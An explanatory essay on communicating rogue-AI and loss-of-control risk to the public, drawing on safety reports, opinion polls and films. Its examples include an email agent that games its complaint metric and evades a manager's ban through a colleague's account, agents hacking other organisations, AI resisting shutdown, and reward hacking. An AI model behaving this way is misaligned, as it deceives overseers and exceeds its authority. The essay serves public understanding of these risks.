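# Explaining the risk of rogue AI to the public without Hollywood

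## What "rogue AI" and "loss of control" mean

"Rogue AI" is the popular name for an AI system that acts in ways people did not authorise. Researchers more often speak of "loss of control", a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop AI systems, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. Neither term implies that a system is conscious or malicious. Many people get their idea of the risk from films in which a machine becomes conscious, hates its makers and sends robots against them. The concern researchers describe begins instead with how companies build these systems.

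### From a model to an agent

A current AI model is an enormous set of numbers and a procedure for calculating with them. Text, images or sound go in as numbers, pass through many layers of arithmetic and come out as a reply, a picture or computer code. The adjustable numbers, called "weights", each set how strongly one small unit in the network affects another.

A programmer who wants to sort a company's mail can write a rule that sends any message containing the word "refund" to accounts. Anyone who dislikes the result can find that line and change it. Training an AI model works differently, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which more than 100 experts synthesise the research. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and when its output falls short, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the next output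 scores slightly better. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, often by giving good scores to outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, which shifts the weights towards producing similar outputs.

A model learns the rules it follows during training, and nobody writes them down. Developers do add instructions in ordinary language, but how the model responds to them also depends on its training. So when a model behaves oddly, developers can't look up a line of code that explains why, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do.

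A model on its own only turns input into output. Developers make it an AI agent by adding software that acts on the output. The model produces a command such as "open this message", the software executes it and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. The agent may also use a browser, a code editor, a memory file or other programs. If a model tends to produce bad messages, someone using it as a drafting assistant can throw the drafts away, but an agent built on the same model will already have sent them.

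### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended. "Pursues" here describes a pattern in behaviour and doesn't imply an inner life. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going there had always scored well because the coin had always been there, so the training had never separated reaching that spot from fetching the coin.

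Misalignment can also come from the way a system is scored. In another experiment, people gave feedback on a system's answers, and the system got better at convincing them it was right without becoming more accurate. This is gaming the measure, which means scoring well on a test or reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its customer email and asks it to keep the number of open complaints low.

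- An employee tells the agent to write to customers in the name of their bank and ask for passwords, and it does. That is misuse. The agent is a tool and the harmful aim belongs to the employee.
- The agent misreads a date and promises a delivery for the wrong week. That is an ordinary malfunction. It is a plain mistake, and nothing in the agent's behaviour tends towards it.
- The agent closes complaints without answering them, because closing them brings the number down. That is misalignment, and it will go on for as long as the number is what counts.
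- The manager forbids the agent to close complaints, and it goes on closing them through a colleague's account. Now it is acting outside its authority, which is all that "rogue" needs to mean.

If the manager can then switch the agent off and restore the complaints from a backup, the company has had only a temporary problem. It would become a loss of control if the manager could no longer stop the agent or undo the damage.

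In practice, these categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. They also acknowledge that someone could build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control. That would be both misuse and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

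### Three senses of "loss of control"

People who say "loss of control" may mean that someone has failed to constrain a particular AI system, that AI systems have taken over, or that people can no longer control the things they care about. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

Even when "loss of control" means a failure to constrain a system, the threshold varies a lot. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The email agent falls far short of that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The email agent might already meet it. Two people can therefore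 agree about what happened in an incident but disagree about whether it was a loss of control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that most discussion of loss of control is about takeover, in which very capable, misaligned systems gain the upper hand over people. Bengio and colleagues argue that three conditions must hold at once for this kind of event to happen. The systems must be able to undermine control, which includes evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. They must tend to use that ability in harmful ways. And people must deploy them with the access and permissions to do damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists outcomes that range from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and adds that irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction.

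Chin and colleagues prefer to define control from the human side, as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry however good the harvest. Similarly, control over an AI system is worth little if people cannot get food, shelter or company. People can lose those things without any AI system gaining power, because a system can disrupt what they depend on. Suppose the email agent obeys every instruction for five years, and by then nobody at the company knows the customers or can tell whether the agent's answers are any good. The company still controls the agent in the narrow sense but has lost control of its own business. The *Singapore Consensus* counts this kind of passive, often gradual, ceding of control as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also call it "passive", but leave it out of their chapter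 on loss of control.

Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, under their wide definition, already exists and has existed for a long time, so the term no longer describes something specific to advanced AI. But the definition helps expose a missing step in many accounts, which move from "nobody can stop this system" to "people lose what they care about" without showing how the first leads to the second. A sceptic is entitled to ask for that link.

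### How far experts disagree

Individual estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade (The Korea Times, *AI industry debate*). His estimate is not fully comparable with the other two because it has a time limit and covers only extinction, while an existential catastrophe can also include a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive.

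Surveys give a steadier but unclear picture. The largest that Field cites, by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 40% of them saw a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. Field's own survey asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with various statements, so it measures attitudes, not probabilities. The last three columns of the table give their average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

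| Statement in the survey by Field | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
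| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The statement about self-preservation concerns what researchers call an instrumental goal, something a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Staying switched on is the standard example. The groups have fairly similar opinions on this statement, but they disagree about the off switch and about whether people exaggerate the danger.

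These numbers need caution because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research, and takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the survey provides no way to separate the two explanations.

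Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the severe sense they use. But their evidence stops before December 2025, and the incidents that put the subject in the news came later.

### Why the question became public in 2026

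In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies worked harder on safeguards. The Korea Times defined "goes rogue" as acting beyond the task it was set. Some people dispute whether the word fits these cases.

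Pollsters soon asked the public about it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% rated the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI as high, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap is probably due more to the different questions than to a change in opinion, since people can be concerned about something that could happen without rating the risk as high.

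Support for keeping AI under control is more common than belief in extinction from AI or fear of it. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 American adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, and 64% said AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

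The public also doesn't think mainly of machines with aims of their own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. In the Ipsos poll, 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is close to the sense of control that Chin and colleagues defend. In Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh, according to *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026). Chapman collected those answers in the spring, before the July incidents, so the incidents cannot be the only cause of the worry.

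The worry has also become more partisan in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

The most recent figures come from an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November 2026, which asked whether fears that AI could escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda published the results as *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real"). About 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, for a total of 59%, slightly below the "more than 60%" given in the newspaper's text. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Older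 Russians were more worried, whereas in the Associated Press-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

### Understanding the concern and expecting disaster

A person can understand all this and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. A Bloomberg editorial from October 2026, carried by The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, is one example. It blames the recent incidents largely on flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate, and says there is no expert consensus behind the extinction scenarios. But it argues that even unlikely risks deserve serious attention, and calls for outside audits and tests of high-risk models.

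Many experts seem to combine the two attitudes as well. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who understands the concern can explain what would have to go wrong, and in what order, and may still put the odds close to zero.

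## What films teach people about AI, and whether to use them

People who have never read about AI safety can still describe how a machine might turn on its makers, because they know the story from films. Some of that story matches what researchers worry about, and some makes those worries harder to explain. Before deciding whether to use the films, it helps to split the story into separate claims and check each one.

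### Five claims in the film picture

The familiar picture makes five claims about dangerous AI:

- It has a humanoid body.
- It wakes up at a particular moment, and the trouble starts then.
- It hates people or wants revenge.
- It attacks suddenly and openly, and a war follows.
- A hero defeats it.

Of the six well-known films in the table below, only *The Matrix* comes close to making all of these claims.

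| Film | Humanoid body | Awakening | Hatred or revenge | Open war | Hero wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* (1968) | No | No | No | No | Yes, one survivor disconnects the computer |
| *WarGames* (1983) | No | No | No | Narrowly avoided | Yes |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | The killers have one, Skynet doesn't | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Only inside the simulation | In the backstory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
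| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

In *2001*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft and has a calm voice and a camera lens instead of a body. After it discovers that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills four of the five people on board. It says the mission is too important to let them endanger it.

The Terminator films are harder to classify because the catastrophe is caused by Skynet, a military computer network with no body, rather than by the robot on screen. In the first film, Skynet classes every human being as an enemy and starts a nuclear war. In the second, it learns faster than anyone expected and its frightened operators try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack that will kill them. Neither film shows Skynet hating people, but the second does say that it becomes self-aware, and gives the exact time.

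*The Matrix* does show a machine that hates. A program that polices its simulated world tells a captive that it detests the place and compares humanity to a disease. *Ex Machina* has the most humanlike machine and no war. Ava, a robot with a woman's face, charms the young programmer who has come to test her, and he unlocks the doors. She escapes, her maker dies, and the programmer stays locked inside. Ava speaks of hating her maker, but he also plans to replace her with a newer model, so she would have a reason to leave even if she felt nothing about him.

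The films correctly show that the computer has its power because people gave it that power, but the popular picture tends to leave this out. As the digital rights group EFF points out, the plots of *WarGames* and *The Terminator* both depend on a computer that can launch nuclear weapons or convince people to launch them. Access of this kind is one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for a takeover, along with the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability harmfully. Skynet meets all three conditions, and none of them requires a body, an awakening or hatred.

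### What comes to people's minds

Few people mention a film when asked a neutral question about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, under 2%, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, while 554 mentioned robots.

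Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans that same spring and asked them to describe AI in one word. About 37% thought of a robot or an android. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* describes a survey in which Polish respondents named a humanoid robot more often than anything else as an example of AI. The claim that AI has a body is therefore probably the most widespread of the five. But people also know robots from factories and toy shops, so films can't be the only source.

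People mention films much more when they are asked to imagine a disaster. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. When the interviewers asked for a very negative future involving AI and robots, many students first thought of the Terminator. About a third of the 60 used a film as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Some knew the story only from jokes and other people's conversations. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

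The political scientist Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily. History has few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so the vivid ones come from fiction. Drezner notes that experts draw on fiction too, and is surprised that it doesn't happen more often.

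The idea that AI would hate people seems to be much less widespread than the idea that it would have a body. Nader and colleagues asked respondents to tick which of ten things AI might be able to do, and 228 ticked "take over the world" while only 87 ticked "feel emotion". So at least 141 people thought AI could take over the world but did not say it could feel emotion. Those answers date from 2020, before most people had talked to a chatbot that writes fluent sentences about its feelings, and the numbers may be different now. But they are evidence against the assumption that the public can only imagine a takeover by an angry machine.

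### Whether watching films changes beliefs

A survey can show that people who watch a lot of science fiction have different opinions from people who don't, but it can't show that the films caused the difference. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a question or picture can show cause, but only for what the researchers varied, and they can't randomly assign people to a lifetime of films.

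Americans who often watched science fiction were more favorable toward AI in a University of Delaware survey of March 2020, contrary to the usual complaint that films make people fear it. Among frequent viewers, 67% thought society should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. This is only a correlation, and people who like technology may be more likely to watch films about it.

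Brewer and colleagues, who worked with the same survey, found good reason for that caution. Once they accounted for education, income, politics, gender and several other differences, science fiction viewing had no significant relationship with support for AI. They also had data from a second interview with 1,205 of the same people about six months later, which made the design stronger than a single survey. Viewing didn't predict a change of opinion between the two interviews.

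People's other habits seemed to matter more. Regular viewers of science fiction who never talked about technology with friends or family had a predicted support for AI of 2.65 on a scale from 0 to 4 at the second interview, compared with 1.77 for those who talked about it nearly every day. But among people who followed technology news closely, regular viewers were more supportive than non-viewers, at 2.89 compared with 2.30. Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening machines make better conversation than helpful ones, while the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made the menacing films look exaggerated. That is plausible but speculative, and the combinations of viewing with conversation or news explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's opinions.

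Nader and colleagues found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. People who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were somewhat more likely to think so, with odds 1.3 times as high. In the published counts, about 24% of those who found the portrayals realistic believed a takeover was possible, compared with 19% of those who found them unrealistic. Given the size of the two groups, that gap could easily be chance, and the paper's firmer result probably comes from also counting people who had no view on realism. Even a solid link wouldn't show which belief led to the other, because someone who already expects a takeover will naturally find a film about one realistic.

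People who found the portrayals realistic were also much more likely to be optimistic about AI's future, and less likely to think AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, so they weren't simply learning fear from films.

In an experiment they describe in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Some people read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Half gave their opinion on the weapons after answering questions about which science fiction films they had seen, and half gave it before. Neither the wording nor thinking about films first made a significant difference to their opinions.

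People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they were asked about films first. So a reminder of the films can have an effect, but only on people who know them very well. The experiment can't show that the films caused the fans' opposition, because the researchers didn't control who was a fan. It is also about weapons, which people can fear for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. When Young and Carpenter let respondents explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

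That may be why fans in this study look more hostile than fans in the Delaware survey, which asked about AI in general. Fans can also be hopeful and worried at once. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators and found that people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI art and also more likely to believe the generators would take jobs.

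The Budapest interviews illustrate how people use films when they think about AI. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight students said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had referred to it. Hardly any took the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth, exaggerated for the story, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more positive about AI. The interviews can't measure how far films changed anyone's mind, and 60 students don't represent Hungary or the wider world.

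Vicsek and Pinter held half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and the other half in 2024–25. In the second round, more students drew on their own use of AI systems and talked about misinformation, jobs and fairness. Some felt that using the systems made the films seem exaggerated, while others thought that such fluent chatbots made the films more believable. The two rounds involved different students, and the world changed in other ways between them, so the contrast doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift. But it makes sense that people rely less on films when they have other sources of information about AI.

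The students also found it much easier to describe a terrible future than a good one. Their disasters had plots, with uprisings, dictatorships and bands of survivors, but their good futures were mostly today's world with better household gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think films supply ready-made stories about terrible futures but almost none about good ones. On this account, a film can affect how people think about AI without making them believe its plot will come true.

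### The dispute over *The Terminator*

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, whether the danger was real. Piper disliked the comparison and thought it had hurt the cause, because it makes people think of gun-carrying machines that hate humanity and a time traveller who saves the day, and anyone who thinks that is the worry will find it absurd. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, quoted the exchange and argued against her. Yglesias then also defended the comparison in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring.

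skluug and Yglesias both base their case on Skynet. It is more powerful than the people who built it and has different aims, which skluug considers the core of the real concern. In Yglesias's reading of the first film, the military told Skynet to eliminate threats and it counts everyone as a threat, which is a clear case of misalignment. In the second film, Skynet fights back because it can't achieve its goals once it is off, so staying on is an instrumental goal. Piper is therefore wrong that Skynet hates people, since it kills them because they are in its way.

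Her other claims are better supported. The films spend nearly all their running time on androids, and Yglesias accepts that most viewers remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun and little about Skynet. This misleads people. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that tried to calm fears of the Terminator by pointing out that AI systems were a long way from controlling a body. That would comfort somebody who thinks the danger is an android, but it shouldn't, because Skynet does its damage with missiles and an AI agent can do plenty with an internet connection.

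The awakening is also misleading, because it suggests that there is nothing to worry about until a machine becomes conscious and that everyone will notice when it does. The war misleads because people and machines fight on fairly equal terms. That makes for a better film, but skluug concedes that a fight against a system far cleverer than people would be one-sided. He takes this to mean that the real danger is worse than the film. It also means that someone who pictures a long war has the wrong idea of when people would have to act.

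The hero of *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor, tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. Yglesias likes the third film because it shows that she only delayed the war. Rival armed forces all want such systems, so destroying one laboratory doesn't stop the others. He thinks this gives people a realistic sense of the political problem, and it does, but only if they remember the film.

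*The Terminator* also covers only takeover, which leaves out a large part of the subject. A company whose staff slowly forget how to run the business because an obedient AI agent does everything has lost control in the sense that Chin and colleagues defend, even though the agent is nothing like Skynet.

There is little evidence on whether the comparison makes people dismiss the risk. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 35% called the Terminator films' portrayal of AI realistic and 49% called it unrealistic. The team also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought such a catastrophe realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the film. The participant thought it more likely that an AI that was brilliant in one respect and "extremely stupid in another way" would ruin the world while trying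 to optimise some product. That is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, so watching the film evidently hadn't stopped this person from understanding the idea.

However, one focus group member in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* had first learned about AI from Schwarzenegger's films and took from them that AI was "a fantasy world". Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble a film plot, although they didn't measure this. Their interviews suggest a milder problem than the ridicule Piper fears. The students were more likely to place the danger in a later century than to laugh at the films, but that also gives them little reason to act now.

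Supporters of the comparison have other arguments, the best of which is skluug's point about honesty. A speaker who insists that the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes a machine that resists shutdown and kills everyone, will sound confused or evasive. skluug's appeal to the philosopher Toby Ord is less convincing. Ord has described how two asteroid films in the 1990s helped win support for watching the sky, but the films weren't the only influence, since the news had covered a comet striking Jupiter a few years earlier. Ord also doubts that other catastrophic risks can repeat the success. Yglesias argues that since AI researchers who aren't worried complain about the film, those who are worried should embrace it. But the complaints only show that the film frightens people, not that it helps them understand the risk.

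*KISS AI Safety* (2026), named after the engineering motto "Keep It Simple, Stupid", makes the case more bluntly. It proposes a four-sentence pitch: companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people; nobody understands how the machines work; the evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate; and if that stays true, people will lose control of their future or die. The public already knows the idea of building something powerful and losing control of it, so the post recommends using that idea and correcting the details, for example by replacing the robot skeletons with an engineered virus.

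The author reports that the pitch worked on non-technical people but gives no measure of success. The pitch is easy to follow, but its last sentence jumps from machines that deceive people to the end of humanity, with no explanation of how one leads to the other. Replacing the skeletons with a virus doesn't help much, because it removes the body but keeps the sudden attack.

In interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, some experts worried that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from more pressing problems. One said that a story being easy to tell doesn't mean it describes the greatest risk. This is a fair warning, but it applies to any vivid account of the risk, not just those that mention a film.

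*The Terminator* is perhaps most useful for answering people who bring it up themselves. Yglesias imagines someone asking a safety researcher whether the job has to do with the Terminator. The researcher says that it basically does, though the concern is the part where a system built to defend the country decides that humanity is the threat, not the androids with shotguns. This reply starts from the listener's own idea and corrects the misleading parts in a sentence or two.

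A speaker has less reason to bring the film up first. If under 2% of Americans think of the Terminator or Skynet when they hear "artificial intelligence", an explanation that opens with the film will make many people think of androids when they otherwise wouldn't have. The share would surely be higher if the question were about dangerous AI, as it was in Budapest. This is a judgement, because none of the studies above tested whether people understood an explanation better with or without the comparison.

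### *WarGames* as a teaching example

*WarGames* is less famous but contains fewer misleading claims. At the start, missile crews fail to fire during a drill, and the government gives their job to a computer. A teenager, David, breaks into it while looking for new video games. He starts one called Global Thermonuclear War and picks Las Vegas as his first target. The military sees the attack on its screens, launches bombers and prepares its missiles. David's parents make him turn the game off, but the computer keeps playing because it is built to win. When David asks whether this is a game or real, the computer asks him what the difference is.

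That exchange illustrates the problem very well. The computer, which isn't angry and hasn't become conscious, has real missiles and an objective under which a real war is no worse than a simulated one.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), a scholar of technology law and ethics uses the film *WarGames* to explain this year's hacking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The scholar defines the problem as an AI pursuing a fixed objective, and argues that it should surprise no one when software tries every available option if its limits haven't been specified. The scholar objects to headlines about agents "going rogue" partly because they suggest that the companies could have done little to prevent it.

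The film supports that argument well on access, because someone chose to connect the computer to the missiles, just as developers choose what an AI agent can reach. It is less helpful on behaviour. Developers can't simply write down every limit for a system whose rules come from training, and the system may not follow the limits they do write down. Anyone who learns from the film that developers just need to specify the limits will underestimate how hard this is.

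The ending is also too comforting. David gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It applies this to nuclear war and calls off the attack just in time. *WarGames* fully matches only one of the five claims in the film picture, that the hero wins. A teacher can get around this by stopping the story before the end and asking what would have happened if the computer hadn't learned.

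A more practical drawback of *WarGames* is that many people haven't seen it. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, people most often named the Terminator films, *I, Robot*, *A.I.*, *2001* and *Star Trek*. *WarGames* was not among the top answers, so with most audiences, whoever uses it has to tell the story. That takes a minute or so, but listeners then hear the parts that matter without having to pick them out of an action film.

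### Robot pictures in the news

Newspapers can use film images of AI even in stories that never mention a film. In a 2018 interview with Sam Harris that skluug quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with the Terminator. Public health researchers who work with AI made a similar complaint about the reporting itself in *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, where one said that the press covers AI as if it came from films.

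Suppose a newspaper reports on the email agent that kept closing complaints against its manager's orders, and an editor illustrates the story with a metal skull with red eyes. Before they start reading, readers get the impression that the agent has a body and is hostile. The picture also suggests that a dangerous AI system is easy to recognise, when this one looks like an ordinary email account. It leaves out the people who gave the agent its access and its target.

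In a 2018 thesis that combined an analysis of news coverage with an experiment, Obozintsev concluded that images of threatening computers and killer robots resonate with audiences and give them a foundation for understanding AI. This conclusion rests partly on what participants wrote in their own words, which shows that people have these images in mind but not how much a particular image changes their opinion.

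Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested how descriptions and pictures of AI affect support for it, in a randomised experiment on 1,936 American adults. All participants read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, some that it brings dangers and could end humanity, some both, and the rest neither. Participants also saw either Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly real-world robots, film villains (Skynet's logo with a Terminator, and Ultron), or no picture. Afterwards they said how far they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it.

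The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but they did in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support ranged from 2.22 among people who read about the dangers and saw Skynet and Ultron to 2.70 among those who read about the benefits and saw the voice assistants. The researchers assigned both text and pictures at random, so they can claim that the combination caused the difference, but the effect was small and came from a single brief exposure. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret the pictures without the text.

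Pictures can sway people more on other subjects. *A Clearer Picture*, by Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, reports an experiment with news about war and conflict in which images alone shifted opinions and intentions more than text alone. A picture of a Terminator may have had less effect because, unlike a war photograph, it doesn't show anything real.

These findings are about support for AI and provide little evidence about how people understand it. A robot picture might leave people's support unchanged and still convince them that AI is a kind of robot. Bingaman and colleagues did not ask participants in their experiment what AI is or how it could go wrong, so the main objection to these pictures remains untested. There is some evidence that good wording can help. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) describes message tests in which the most effective plain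 definitions of AI made participants focus less on it as sentient or conscious.

Better Images of AI, a collaboration that runs a free picture library, asks editors to stop using humanoid robots, glowing brains and streams of blue code. It offers pictures of the hardware, the data and the people who build, use or live with the systems. These are more accurate, and they show the people responsible, whom the usual images leave out. In a story about loss of control, though, a photograph of a data centre explains nothing, even if it doesn't mislead anyone. An editor with the story about the email agent might do better to show the agent's actual record of actions, with the manager's instruction at the top and the closed complaints underneath.

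## Harm without hatred or consciousness

An AI system can do serious harm just by being good at what its training rewarded. If an email agent was rewarded for reducing the number of open complaints, it may close them without fixing the problems. When one of those complaints is about a boiler that leaks fumes, the family living with it may die. The agent has nothing against the family, but their safety had no effect on its score.

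### What "goal" means here

When researchers say that an AI agent has a goal, they need only mean that it keeps steering towards some outcome when circumstances change, not that it wishes for anything. A ball rolling down a hill has no goal in this sense, because a plank across its path will stop it. A satnav does have one, because when the driver misses a turning it works out another route to the same address, and does so again after the next mistake. Anyone can identify that goal by blocking the route and watching what the satnav does, without knowing whether it wants to arrive.

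The email agent passes the same test. When the manager forbade it to close complaints, it got the same result by closing them through a colleague's account. The test can also correct a wrong guess about the agent's goal. In a quiet week, that goal might seem to be satisfying customers rather than closing complaints, because satisfied customers don't complain. An observer can tell which goal the agent has only when the two require different actions, as with a complaint that is easy to close but hard to solve.

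This way of talking owes a lot to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his view roughly as saying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system really has goals, only how well it works to describe the system that way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns the idea into a formula that measures how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a particular outcome. The formula has no term for feelings, and a chess program would do well on such a measure because it finds wins from positions nobody ever showed it.

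### A robot that covers its camera

Suppose a company trains a robot to clean a room with ten dirty spots and scores it using a ceiling camera. The robot starts with 10 points and loses 1 for every spot the camera can still see at the end and 0.1 for every minute it takes. Cleaning a spot takes three minutes, so cleaning the whole room takes 30 minutes and scores 10 − 0 − 3 = 7. Throwing a cloth over the camera takes one minute and scores 10 − 0 − 0.1 = 9.9, because a covered camera sees no dirt.

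When the company finds the cloth, it changes the scoring to take off 20 points if anything covers the camera. The robot can still sweep the dirt under the rug, which takes one minute per spot.

| What the robot does | Minutes | First score | Changed score | Spots removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans all ten spots | 30 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Covers the camera | 1 | 9.9 | −10.1 | 0 |
| Sweeps the dirt under the rug | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

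Sweeping dirt under the rug always scored higher than cleaning, but nobody noticed because the cloth scored higher still. The company can add a penalty for lumps in the rug, and another for the next trick, but each penalty only covers a trick that somebody has thought of. Sending a person to inspect the room would be a better measure, but the score would then depend on what the inspector notices, and a robot could learn to clean only where inspectors look.

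The table shows which behaviour scores highest, but a system doesn't always learn that behaviour. Training strengthens what the system has tried, so a robot that never covers the camera may well learn to clean. This is partly why a bad score can seem to work for years, and why it may fail with a more capable robot, which tries more things.

### When the measure is wrong

Bengio and colleagues call this first kind of failure "goal misspecification," meaning that the goal people give the system doesn't fully match the one they have in mind. In the classic example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, where it kept hitting the same few targets and never finished the race.

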